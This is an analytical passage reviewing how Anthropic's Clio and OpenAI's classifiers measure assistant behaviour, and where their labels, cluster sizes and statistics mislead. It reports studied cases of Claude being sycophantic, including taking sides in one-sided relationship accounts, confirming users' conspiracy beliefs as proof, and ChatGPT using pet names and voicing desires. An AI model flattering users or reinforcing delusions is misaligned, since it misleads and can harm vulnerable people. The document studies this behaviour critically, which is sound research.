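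The Oxford figure excludes one facet that Anthropic withheld completely because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own teams deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. Outside groups couldn't do the same because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was only a partial substitute because its users lean towards casual and creative requests. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's data.

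The groups were free to publish findings Anthropic might dislike. Under the contract, Anthropic could review their work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy. Still, Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the runs and made the final decision about which clusters to share. It also published the clusters the groups received, so other researchers can question the interpretation, but they cannot check the labels against the conversations.

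Anthropic still uses Clio for its own studies. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week to show how people use Claude for politics. It reports separate figures for the United States, whereas the 2024 version of Clio did not support analysis by geography.

### What can go wrong when reading clusters

Anthropic's guidance to its partners on interpreting the clusters is mostly about how to avoid overstating a problem. A common cause of overstatement is a facet that requires an answer for every conversation. If a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running, the model will always give one, and may conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running.

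The same thing happens with questions about faults. If Claude made a mistake in 5,000 out of 250,000 conversations, a facet with the question "What did Claude do wrong?" will also produce criticisms of the other 245,000, and these will form clusters that look like findings. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

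Descriptions also tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation. The prompts for naming broader categories slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff who are looking for misuse. Claude also tends to mention a problem, however small, when asked to assess a conversation. A cluster of chats in which Claude agreed with the user may therefore be labelled something like "uncritical sycophancy", and correct answers without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence". In a study of flattery, a "sycophancy" label is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence that Claude flattered anyone.

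Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently each time. A run may split one behaviour across several clusters or mix several behaviours in a small one. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to meet the threshold, which keeps their conversations in the results but can combine unrelated activities under one description.

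Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. If a user asks for a bread recipe and then for an opinion on a business plan, the conversation may count only as a recipe request. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open clusters to learn what each category contains.

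### Accuracy on topics and on behaviour

The published accuracy figures apply to facets about the topic of a conversation. The 2024 tests did not validate facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic warns against citing the figures for those. For example, no published test shows that the 94% accuracy reported for Clio extends to detecting flattery.

The 2024 tests did include one judgement, the score for how concerning a conversation is. Across the 200 chats staff reviewed, the model's and staff's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means both put the chats in the same order. This is a strong result, but rank correlation measures only order. If the model had scored most chats one point too high, the correlation could have been the same, but the share of chats above any given score would have been wrong.

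Judging behaviour is difficult even for people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disagrees with them. It measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed share of matching labels and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For labels of what happened to the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between a language model and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. The model agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, but neither level of agreement is high.

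*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found even lower agreement on a question that seems simpler, whether the assistant had completed the user's task. Two people labelled 300 WildChat conversations and agreed on 62% of them, compared with about 49% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.25). The sample deliberately included many incomplete tasks, which are rare in the full collection, so agreement on ordinary chats would probably be higher. Much of the disagreement came from chats without a real task, such as a user only saying "Hi". None of the available answers fitted these chats, which is the same problem a model has with a forced facet.

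A researcher studying flattery should therefore first check whether people can agree on what counts as flattery. If they can't, a more capable model will not solve the problem, because there is no agreed answer for it to match.

### What grouping by content leaves out

Clio groups conversations by content and uses account information only to check that each cluster includes enough accounts, so it offers only conversation-level analysis. Researchers can still compare types of user if the text reveals the type. For example, they could combine a facet for whether the user claims to be a beginner with one for whether Claude disagrees. This could show that Claude treats beginners more gently on average, but not whether it treats two beginners differently.

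Anthropic's sampling method adds to the difficulty. Suppose five million people each have 20 conversations during the study period, and the sample contains 250,000 of those 100 million conversations. Only about 5,800 people would appear in it more than once, and few of them would have made comparable requests both times. Taking two conversations from each of 125,000 people would keep the sample the same size but yield over 20 times as many pairs. The smallest detectable spread between users would then fall from roughly 8 percentage points to 4, give or take a constant factor, according to the formula of Kania and colleagues.

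The pilot also did not follow people over time. Each study drew its own random sample from a limited period, which Anthropic cites as one reason combining studies would not help anyone identify a user. Anthropic says it would reconsider this assessment if it supported research over longer periods.

Clio may also miss why two answers differ if the reason lies in what Claude remembers from earlier chats. In the 2024 version, a preprocessing step gave special treatment to material that the system had inserted into a chat, such as standing instructions, but Tamkin and colleagues do not explain how much of this material reached the model that extracted the facets.

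Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, after outside auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This should make the descriptions safer to publish, but small groups will likely become harder to study, because clusters that barely met the old minimum will disappear or merge with others.

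## What samples of conversations show about the assistant's behaviour

Anthropic has used Clio to study what Claude does as well as what users ask for. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, a model labelled Claude's conduct in each conversation, for example whether it resisted or flattered the user. All four analyse each conversation separately and never compare two from the same person. They show how often Claude behaves in a certain way and in which kinds of conversation, but inferring differences between users from these results requires further assumptions.

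*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values Claude expresses and how it responds to users' values. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured how often Claude pushes back in emotional conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning that they could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy when users ask what to do in their own lives.

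| Subject | Sample | Conversations studied | What the model judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 700,000 from February 2025 | 308,210 that called for subjective judgement | Whether Claude supports, reframes or resists the user's values | Support in 42.7%, resistance in 5.4% |
| Emotional support | About 4.5 million from April 2025 | 131,484 with an emotional or psychological purpose | Whether Claude pushes back or refuses | Pushback in under 10% of supportive conversations |
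| Disempowerment | 1.5 million from December 2025 | All, after a quick screen for irrelevant ones | How far the conversation could distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% |
| Personal guidance | 1 million from March and April 2026 | 37,657 from different users | Whether Claude is sycophantic | Sycophancy in 9% |

These rates are hard to compare. The figures for values are shares of all 308,210 conversations, but in over a third of those the model found no user values for Claude to respond to. Where it did find some, Claude supported them about 66% and resisted them about 8% of the time. In the emotional support study, "pushback" covers both refusing dangerous weight-loss advice and questioning a user's harsh view of themselves. A low rate of pushback is also weak evidence of flattery, since many requests contain nothing to object to.

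### How reliable the labels are

The labelling models agree with people at high rates, but a poor labeller could also score highly on some of these tests. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a test in which three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude agreed with them 89.8% of the time on whether the assistant had pushed back. If fewer than 10% of conversations contain pushback, a program that always answered "no" would be right more than 90% of the time. Conversations that users send in as feedback may contain more pushback than usual, which would make the test harder, but overall agreement still doesn't measure how many of the rare cases the model finds.

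Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a weak test, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones, which matter most here. The quick screen also missed slightly more than 10% of conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale, which by itself would make the published rates a little too low.

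In the values study, reviewers checked 80 conversations and agreed with 90% of the labels for how Claude responded to the user's values. They found it hard to separate ordinary helpfulness from strong support. The labelling model also tended to record strong support when a user asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the six reviewers agreed with one another.

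The wording of a prompt can change the results considerably. In the values study, the model identified user values in 45% of conversations when the prompt counted only values stated explicitly. It identified them in 64% with the prompt about Claude's response, which also counted values the user strongly implied.

### Differences between topics

Claude is much more sycophantic on some topics than on others. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped the user interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest. Relationships were the topic of 12% of all the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate for all topics other than relationships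 was about 7%.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions. The figure was about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

More frequent pushback from users seems to explain very little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance, though Anthropic offers it as one possible reason. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, so six points more pushback should add only about 0.5 points of sycophancy (0.06 × 9). The actual gap between relationships and other topics is about 18 points. Unless pushback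 has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, most of the gap must come from something else, such as users' one-sided accounts.

Huang and colleagues found that Claude's values vary with the task too. It expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when giving relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events. They measured these links with the adjusted residual (O − E)/√(E(1 − p)(1 − q)). Here O is the number of times a value and a task occur together, E is the number expected if they were unrelated, and p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. They counted residuals above 4.33 as statistically significant.

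This measure grows with the square root of the number of observations. With 300,000 observations, a correlation of 0.008 is enough to reach 4.33. The link between "historical accuracy" and controversial events scored 24.55, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.045. That link is not necessarily trivial, because rare values and tasks can have a low correlation even when they are closely linked. A high score means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it is a poor guide to how much Claude's behaviour changes.

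Someone who asks mainly about relationships will encounter more sycophancy than someone who asks mainly about money, even if Claude treats everyone alike. Comparing only users' conversations about relationships would not fully correct for this, because a user who can't decide on an anniversary present gives Claude less opportunity for flattery than one who wants it to confirm that their husband is a narcissist.

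The rates also don't show how many people are affected. Suppose every user has 100 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs. If these conversations were spread at random, about 7% of users would have at least one in a year. If they were concentrated among users who had about 50 each, only about 0.15% of users would be affected.

### Changes over time and between models

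Clio can also track changes in Claude's behaviour, but the users in the sample may change at the same time. Sharma and colleagues applied their labels to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

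A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also increased within those topics. The rise may partly reflect changes in who gives feedback and why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model eliminates those mistakes, and with them the complaints, the 50 conversations will go from 5% of the sample to 8.3% even if Claude handles them the same way. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about personal problems. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause, and note that it was too gradual to be explained entirely by the new models.

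In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Some people may like being agreed with, and a company that trains its models on such ratings could reinforce the behaviour. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

METR's project in the 2026 pilot compares models by how much time they save people who use Claude Code. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that estimate with the time the task took with different Claude models. Early results that Anthropic published in August 2026, before METR had finished its write-up, suggest that newer models save considerably more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. If Claude guessed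 twice the true time for every task, each model would appear to save more time than it does, but the ratio between the models' speedups would still be correct. The comparison would be misleading if Claude overestimated some kinds of task more than others and people used the newer models for different kinds of task.

One way to avoid this problem is to give different models the same conversation. For its guidance study, Anthropic selected conversations from user feedback in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a newer model as if that model had written the earlier replies, and graded what the model wrote next. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Both models received the same user messages, so differences in what users ask cannot explain this difference.

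If Anthropic picked some of the conversations because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, the test is biased against Opus 4.6 and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic had also trained the new model on invented relationship conversations designed to address the problem, but it says it can't tell how much this helped, because many other things changed between the two models.

### Who influences whom within a conversation

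Oxford's project in the pilot studied how Claude's behaviour relates to users' feelings. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. Like METR, the Oxford group was still finishing its write-up in August 2026.

You can't tell from labels for whole conversations whether Claude is warmer to cheerful people or its warmth makes people cheerful. Suppose half of all users arrive cheerful, Claude is warm to 80% of them and to 20% of the others, and nobody's mood changes. Now suppose instead that Claude is warm to a random half of users, whatever their mood, and that 80% of those users become cheerful, compared with 20% of the rest. In both cases, 40% of conversations have a warm Claude and a cheerful user, 40% have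 neither, and 20% have one without the other. The labels would look the same, even though Claude treats cheerful people differently only in the first case.

The topic could also affect both the user and the assistant. People planning a holiday are often in a good mood, and an assistant may answer questions about holidays more warmly than questions about a tax bill, whoever asks them.

The tone of one side of a conversation may also affect how the labelling model classifies the other. For example, warmth and cheerfulness might each occur in half of conversations and be unrelated. If the model labelled both sides correctly in 80% of conversations, and in the other 20% gave both the same label based on a single impression, positive half of the time, it would label 60% of users cheerful when it labelled Claude warm and 40% when it didn't. The labelling alone would produce this 20-point gap.

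Researchers could reduce these problems by labelling the messages separately and in order. The user's first message comes before anything Claude says in that conversation. If cheerful first messages tend to get warm first replies, Claude's warmth cannot have caused the cheerfulness, unless the user is still pleased with an earlier conversation. In the example above, 80% of cheerful first messages and 20% of other first messages would get warm replies in the first case, but 50% of both groups would in the second. Hiding Claude's reply while the model labels the user's message would also stop the reply's tone from affecting that label. Researchers would still need to account for the topic separately.

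The emotional support study compared the sentiment of the user's first three messages with that of their last three, in conversations with at least six user messages. Sentiment typically rose slightly. Anthropic also checked the distribution of changes, since a small average rise could hide a group of conversations that became much more negative. The distribution had a single peak near zero, and large changes in either direction were uncommon.

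This is some evidence against frequent negative spirals within a conversation. But as Anthropic notes, people may describe a problem in negative terms at the start and discuss it more neutrally later, which would look like an improvement even if Claude did not improve their mood. The distribution is also over individual conversations, with an average of at most 1.15 per user in any category, so it cannot show whether the same people keep getting worse from one conversation to the next. Anthropic did no user-level analysis, and says this makes emotional dependency difficult to study.

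The values study tried to measure how often Claude mirrors a value the user has expressed. Among conversations in which the user expressed a value, Claude mirrored it in 20.1% of those where it was supportive, 15.3% where it reframed the user's values and 1.2% where it strongly resisted them. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since the model labels a response "strong support" when Claude builds on the user's values and "strong resistance" when it promotes opposing ones or refuses.

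Some mirroring would also occur by coincidence. Claude expresses "clarity" in 16.6% of all the subjective conversations, so it would match about one in six users who value clarity even if their values had no effect on it. In other cases, Claude may be doing what the user asked. The users who most often expressed "authenticity" wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications. If someone asks for an advert that sounds authentic and Claude writes one, the labelling model may record the same value for both. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. They generally assume that the user influences Claude because the user speaks first, but their labels do not record which value appeared first.

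Users and Claude may also influence each other. Sharma and colleagues describe a loop in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, in which users seek confirmation, Claude gives it, and users build on it. In one cluster, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them and developed this into elaborate conspiracy theories over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while Claude described ordinary events as proof. In such conversations, Claude more often agreed with what the user already believed than invented false information, which it rarely did.

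These descriptions are plausible, but they come from summaries of clusters, and the study estimates how common each pattern is by assuming that a cluster's description fits every conversation in it. The loop also doesn't show that Claude treats some people worse than others. Claude might agree just as readily with anyone who presented the same suspicion in the same way. If so, the harm to someone who does this every day would still be real, but the remedy would be to change how Claude responds to such claims rather than how it treats particular users.

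The scales mix Claude's conduct with the user's. A severe rating for distorted beliefs depends on Claude's conduct, such as confirming a delusion, while a severe rating for value judgements depends mainly on the user, who "systematically outsources moral judgment". The scale for actions is similar to the one for value judgements. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment when users treated Claude as an authority, but this is partly a matter of definition. They give "You know better than me" as an example of treating Claude as an authority and "I only trust your ethical guidance" as an example of handing over moral judgement. A user who says one could easily say the other, however Claude behaves.

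The Stanford project studied how people and Claude divide up work. Users led the work in almost 75% of conversations, with Claude in a supporting role, and they tended to rework what it wrote instead of copying it. More than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. People often had to clarify a request or correct a misunderstanding, but the researchers found that this frequently improved the result. Stanford's full write-up was available when Anthropic published these findings.

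In the conversations where users did not lead, they may have handed over control or Claude may have taken it. Taking charge more often with users who sound unsure could be a form of per-user divergence, but a count of who led the work would not show this. Most people can stay in control of their work even if a small group does not, so the overall picture is also compatible with the more worrying conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, in which users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and came back for the next one.

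### The finding closest to per-user divergence

Among these results, the one from Anthropic's guidance study comes closest to showing that Claude treats users differently. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user didn't. Each conversation came from a different person, and all of them were asking for the same broad kind of help, so the figures compare two groups of people with roughly similar requests.

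If about 15% of users pushed back, the two rates of 18% and 9% would give an overall rate of about 10%, slightly above the 9% that Anthropic reports. The averages may use different weights, but the gap between the groups would be large in any case.

Differences in broad topic probably explain little of that gap. Relationship conversations would make up about 16% of the conversations with pushback and 11% of those without. If sycophancy depended only on whether the topic was relationships, the rates would be about 9.7% and 8.8%, a difference of one point rather than nine. Differences within a topic could still matter. A strongly one-sided story may make a person more likely to argue with Claude and Claude more likely to agree with them.

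Conversation length could explain much more. Users who push back may have longer conversations, and each reply is another opportunity for sycophancy. If every reply had a 2% chance of being sycophantic, whatever the user did, a conversation with five replies would have a 9.6% chance of containing at least one sycophantic reply, and a conversation with ten would have an 18.3% chance. Comparing conversations of equal length, or counting sycophantic replies instead of conversations, would help rule this out.

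The definition of sycophancy also makes conversations with pushback more likely to be labelled sycophantic. One of the things the classifier considered was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that part of the test if the user challenges it.

On the other hand, the comparison may understate how much Claude gives in to pressure. People usually push back because Claude has said something they dislike. If Claude flatters someone from its first reply, they have little reason to object, and the conversation counts as sycophantic without pushback. Claude may therefore have started out franker than average in the conversations with pushback. To measure the effect of pressure, researchers would need to compare what Claude said immediately before and after the user objected.

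Even if pushback makes Claude more sycophantic, it would produce lasting differences between users only if the same people pushed back repeatedly. Someone may argue with Claude about a break-up and accept its advice about a mortgage the next day. With only one conversation per person, researchers can't tell whether someone pushes back habitually or just did so once.

The original sample may have contained some of the missing information. Anthropic kept only one conversation per user, which reduced the sample from 1 million conversations to about 639,000. This sensibly stopped heavy users from dominating the results, but the roughly 361,000 conversations removed may have come from people who were already in the sample. If 6% of conversations seek guidance and everyone is equally likely to seek it, there would be roughly 1,300 pairs of guidance conversations from the same person, and more if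 some people ask for guidance regularly. Of these 1,300 users, Claude would flatter about 13 in both conversations in world A of the earlier example, and about 42 in world B. That difference is large enough to detect, although an analyst would still need to check whether the people Claude flattered twice had asked about relationships both times.

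## Studies that link automated labels to individual accounts

Unlike Anthropic's samples, OpenAI's study of emotional use kept the links between each person's conversations. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to label more than 3 million conversations and link the labels to each user's account. This let them compare users and follow the same people for up to three months. However, most of the labels describe the user, and those that describe the assistant are hard to interpret.

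### The 25 classifiers

Each classifier is a prompt containing a question about a conversation, which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. The classifiers form two tiers, with five broad ones for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the model, and 20 more specific ones. Of these 20, twelve are about the user, for example whether the user seeks emotional support or prefers the chatbot to people. Six are about the assistant, and two are about exchanges between them, such as agreeing on a title like "girlfriend".

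| Assistant's behaviour | What the classifier looks for |
|---|---|
| Pet name | A word such as "honey" or "sweetie" for the user |
| Personal questions | A personal question, or strong interest in the user |
| Demands | Neediness or clinginess |
| Expression of desire | A wish for something in particular, such as for the user to keep talking |
| Sentience | A claim to be sentient |

Phang and colleagues also mention a classifier for mirroring the user, the behaviour closest to flattery, but their table of prompts doesn't include it.

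Some of the definitions are broad. An assistant's statement "I want to help you with your problem" counts as an expression of desire, although "I hope you have a great day!" does not. Affectionate language from users includes appreciation, so the classifier may flag users who are merely polite. A high rate on one of these classifiers is therefore not always a sign of attachment.

To save computing time, the software runs a specific classifier only if a related broad one returns yes. Otherwise it records a no. This is why there were about 36 million classifications for more than 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25. OpenAI's summary of the study reports nearly 40 million interactions, but that figure probably refers to classifications too.

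The shortcut can distort comparisons of how the assistant treats different users. The broad classifiers mainly detect how the user feels, so the software looks for pet names only in conversations that already seem emotional. Suppose ChatGPT used a pet name in 10% of everyone's conversations, whatever the subject. If half of one user's conversations passed the first tier and only 2% of another's did, their measured rates would be 5% and 0.2%. The first user would seem to hear pet names 25 times as often, even though ChatGPT treats both the same.

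Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but give no accuracy figures. They regard the labels as describing general patterns rather than giving a precise account of any single conversation.

### Heavy users of voice mode

The study covers only Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT and hear it answer in real time. Phang and colleagues expected speech to encourage emotional use more than typing does. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. However, the classifiers work from transcripts, so they miss warmth that is in a speaker's tone but not in the words.

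Each day, the software ranked people by how many Advanced Voice messages they had sent. Anyone in the top 1,000 joined a group of "power users" and stayed in it for the rest of the study, even if they later used voice much less. A random sample of Advanced Voice users served as the control group.

The classifiers only worked on English conversations, so for the detailed comparisons between users, Phang and colleagues kept only power users with more than 80% of their conversations in English. This left about 6,000 people, at a time when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users. The results for individual accounts therefore describe a small and unusual group and don't show how common its behaviour is among ChatGPT users in general.

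### Linked labels without stored text

The software linked each label to an internal user identifier so that the study could follow people over time. The study did not store the conversations themselves. According to the privacy appendix, Phang and colleagues selected power users by message count alone and used the identifier only to connect labels and survey answers, not to add other information about the person. They analysed control users' survey answers only in aggregate.

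Unlike Clio's written descriptions, fixed labels don't need a second model to remove details such as names and employers, because a model that can only answer yes, no or unsure can't accidentally reveal them.

But the linked labels can still be sensitive. For each power user, the software built a dated record of answers to questions such as whether the user had expressed a fear of addiction. The appendix describes no minimum group size or added noise, and the published curves draw on a separate rate for each user, though without names. Whether such linking should require users' consent is both a legal question, under data protection law, and an ethical one.

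### A few users with very high rates

Average rates were higher for power users than for control users on every classifier, and more than twice as high on some. Phang and colleagues give three examples of these larger differences (pet names, expressions of desire and demands), and all three classifiers are about the assistant.

Power users differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. For each user and each classifier, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of conversations that the classifier labeled yes. On most classifiers, this share was near zero for most users, often below 1%. Only the top tenth of users regularly had conversations labeled yes, and for a small number of users the label applied to more than half of their conversations.

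Chance cannot explain rates this high, though it can make some users look unusual. Someone with 20 conversations and a true rate of 1% would almost never have 10 or more labeled yes. Repeated classifier errors are a more serious possibility. For example, the classifier might repeatedly mislabel a user's habitual way of speaking as affectionate.

Phang and colleagues sorted the users separately for each classifier, so it is also unclear how much the top tenths overlap. The users with the most pet names may not be the ones who most often seek support. The study found one group of about 600 users with intensely emotional conversations if the top tenths are mostly the same people, but unusual use among a much larger share of the 6,000 if they are mostly different people.

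### Users with and without custom instructions

Phang and colleagues compared rates for power users who had written custom instructions with rates for those who had not, and found no meaningful difference between the distributions. This suggests that settings did not cause much of the difference between users.

This is limited evidence that custom instructions don't account for the tail, because the comparison depends only on whether a user had written any instructions, not on what they contained. A user who asked for metric units counted the same as one who asked ChatGPT to act like a close friend. If 2% of users with instructions had asked for affection, those users' rates could have risen sharply while the curve for the whole group hardly changed.

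People who write instructions may also differ from people who don't. If they are more practical on average and talk less about their feelings, their choice of topics could make their conversations less emotional and cancel out a slight increase in ChatGPT's warmth from their instructions. To measure the effect of an instruction, a researcher would have to compare the same account before and after the user wrote it, or compare answers to the same message with and without the instruction.

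The study also made no such comparison for memory, which Advanced Voice Mode supported and which can shape answers without any custom instructions.

### Users whose rates rose or fell

To see whether people changed, Phang and colleagues calculated each user's rate for every day and fitted a straight line to it:

r(d) ≈ a + b × d

r(d) is the share of the user's conversations on day d for which the classifier answered yes, a is the starting level and b is the slope. A slope of 0.005 means the rate rises by half a percentage point a day, or 15 points in a month. They fitted a separate line for each classifier and included only people who had used voice mode on at least 14 days, about half of the power users.

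Most slopes were close to zero or slightly negative, but small groups of users had clearly rising or falling rates, which a sample of unconnected conversations could not have revealed.

Some of the steep slopes are probably due to chance. If users have two conversations on each of 14 days, with a constant 10% chance of a yes in each conversation, the fitted line will rise or fall by 18 percentage points or more over the period for roughly a third of them. Researchers could test for this by shuffling the order of each user's days and fitting the lines again. If the shuffled data produced as many steep slopes as the real data, the slopes would not be evidence that anyone had changed.

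The way users entered the group may also have lowered the slopes. They joined on a day when they had talked to ChatGPT unusually often. If people are also more emotional on such days, their rates will start high and then return to normal. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that observing people only after they had become heavy users may have biased the results. For instance, someone who grew attached to ChatGPT in the months before joining might show a high but steady rate.

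### Survey answers from the same accounts

In mid-November 2024, OpenAI showed both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely than control users to call ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed, but the groups were broadly similar.

Phang and colleagues then linked the survey answers to the labels for about 400 users who had spoken mostly English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had higher rates on the broad classifiers. They also more often expressed affection, sought support and described ChatGPT in human terms. In their conversations, ChatGPT used pet names and referred to a relationship more often.

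The survey is a useful check on the labels because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. If the classifiers had mostly picked up noise, their results should not have matched what people said about themselves. But a match between groups doesn't show that the classifier is right about a given person, and the 400 volunteers may not represent other users. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who used only the phone app never saw the survey.

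### How much of the difference comes from the assistant

The pet name result is the closest the study comes to showing that ChatGPT behaves differently with individual users. ChatGPT used pet names more often with people who considered it a friend and with people who talked to it a lot. The simplest explanation is that these users made different requests, since ChatGPT will use pet names more often with someone who asks it to play a romantic partner than with someone who wants help with French verbs.

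Long conversations could also explain part of the difference, as in Anthropic's guidance study, because the software records a yes if the behaviour occurs anywhere in a conversation. Phang and colleagues propose a correction for this:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of labelled messages in the conversation, m is the number labelled yes, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. The score is the chance that K messages picked at random would include at least one yes. With K = 10, one yes among 40 messages scores 0.25 instead of 1, and four score 0.70. When Phang and colleagues applied this to conversations from an accompanying randomised trial, the heaviest users' rates fell relative to the others', but the overall pattern remained. The correction needs a label for every message, so it couldn't be applied to the main analysis of ChatGPT use,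 where the model had labelled each conversation as a whole.

The labels would have allowed a closer comparison than the one Phang and colleagues report. Imagine two users who each express affection in 30 conversations of similar length. If ChatGPT used pet names in 25 of the first user's conversations and 2 of the second's, the difference would be hard to attribute to how often the users were affectionate. A researcher could look for such pairs without reading any text, because each conversation has labels for both the user and the assistant. This comparison would be much more informative than two separate rates, although one user may have explicitly asked for pet names.

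The causes of changes over time are even harder to identify. The labels for the user and for ChatGPT might rise together because the user is going through a divorce and seeking more support, or because ChatGPT has begun asking more personal questions. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information about users' lives to tell these cases apart, which is one reason they also ran the trial.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

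OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses labels to estimate how many users in a given week show signs of a mental health emergency or of heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

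For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these small percentages correspond to around 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

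Together, the shares of users and messages also show how concentrated the signs of emotional attachment are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If 0.03% of messages showed emotional attachment and these were spread at random, about 0.8% of users would have sent at least one in a week. OpenAI estimates 0.15%, which implies about five such messages per affected user. This calculation assumes that OpenAI used the same standard for messages and users, but the result fits the earlier finding that a few people account for much of the emotional use.

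A weekly figure doesn't show whether the same people appear every week. If they do, emotional attachment affects 0.15% of users over a year, which would suggest lasting dependence. If different people appear each week, it affects nearly 8%, which would suggest many short periods of distress. The two cases would call for different responses. OpenAI could distinguish them by linking labels over several weeks, but it would then have to keep a longer record of people who may be in crisis.

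The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI acknowledges that its system must accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 0.05% of users are truly attached, and a classifier finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145% of users (0.045% correctly and 0.1% wrongly), nearly three times the true share. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change considerably as its methods improve.

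In the same release, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by about 80% in real conversations about emotional reliance, and by about 65% in those about suicide and in difficult ones about other mental health problems. OpenAI also reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on a separate set of deliberately difficult test conversations about emotional reliance.

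These figures are averages over conversations, so an 80% reduction might have left a fifth of the affected users with as many bad replies as before. Those users might be the ones with long histories of emotional conversations, which test conversations are least likely to reproduce. OpenAI did build a set of long conversations for its suicide and self-harm tests, and it estimates that its latest models stayed reliable in over 95% of cases.

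When OpenAI had clinicians rate its models' replies, two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Clinicians will therefore also disagree about whether some differences in how ChatGPT responds to two distressed users are faults or sensible adjustments.

OpenAI also began to send sensitive conversations to safer models. Two people who selected the same model may therefore receive answers from different models because one of them seems distressed. This would appear in account-level data as a difference between users, one that OpenAI intended.

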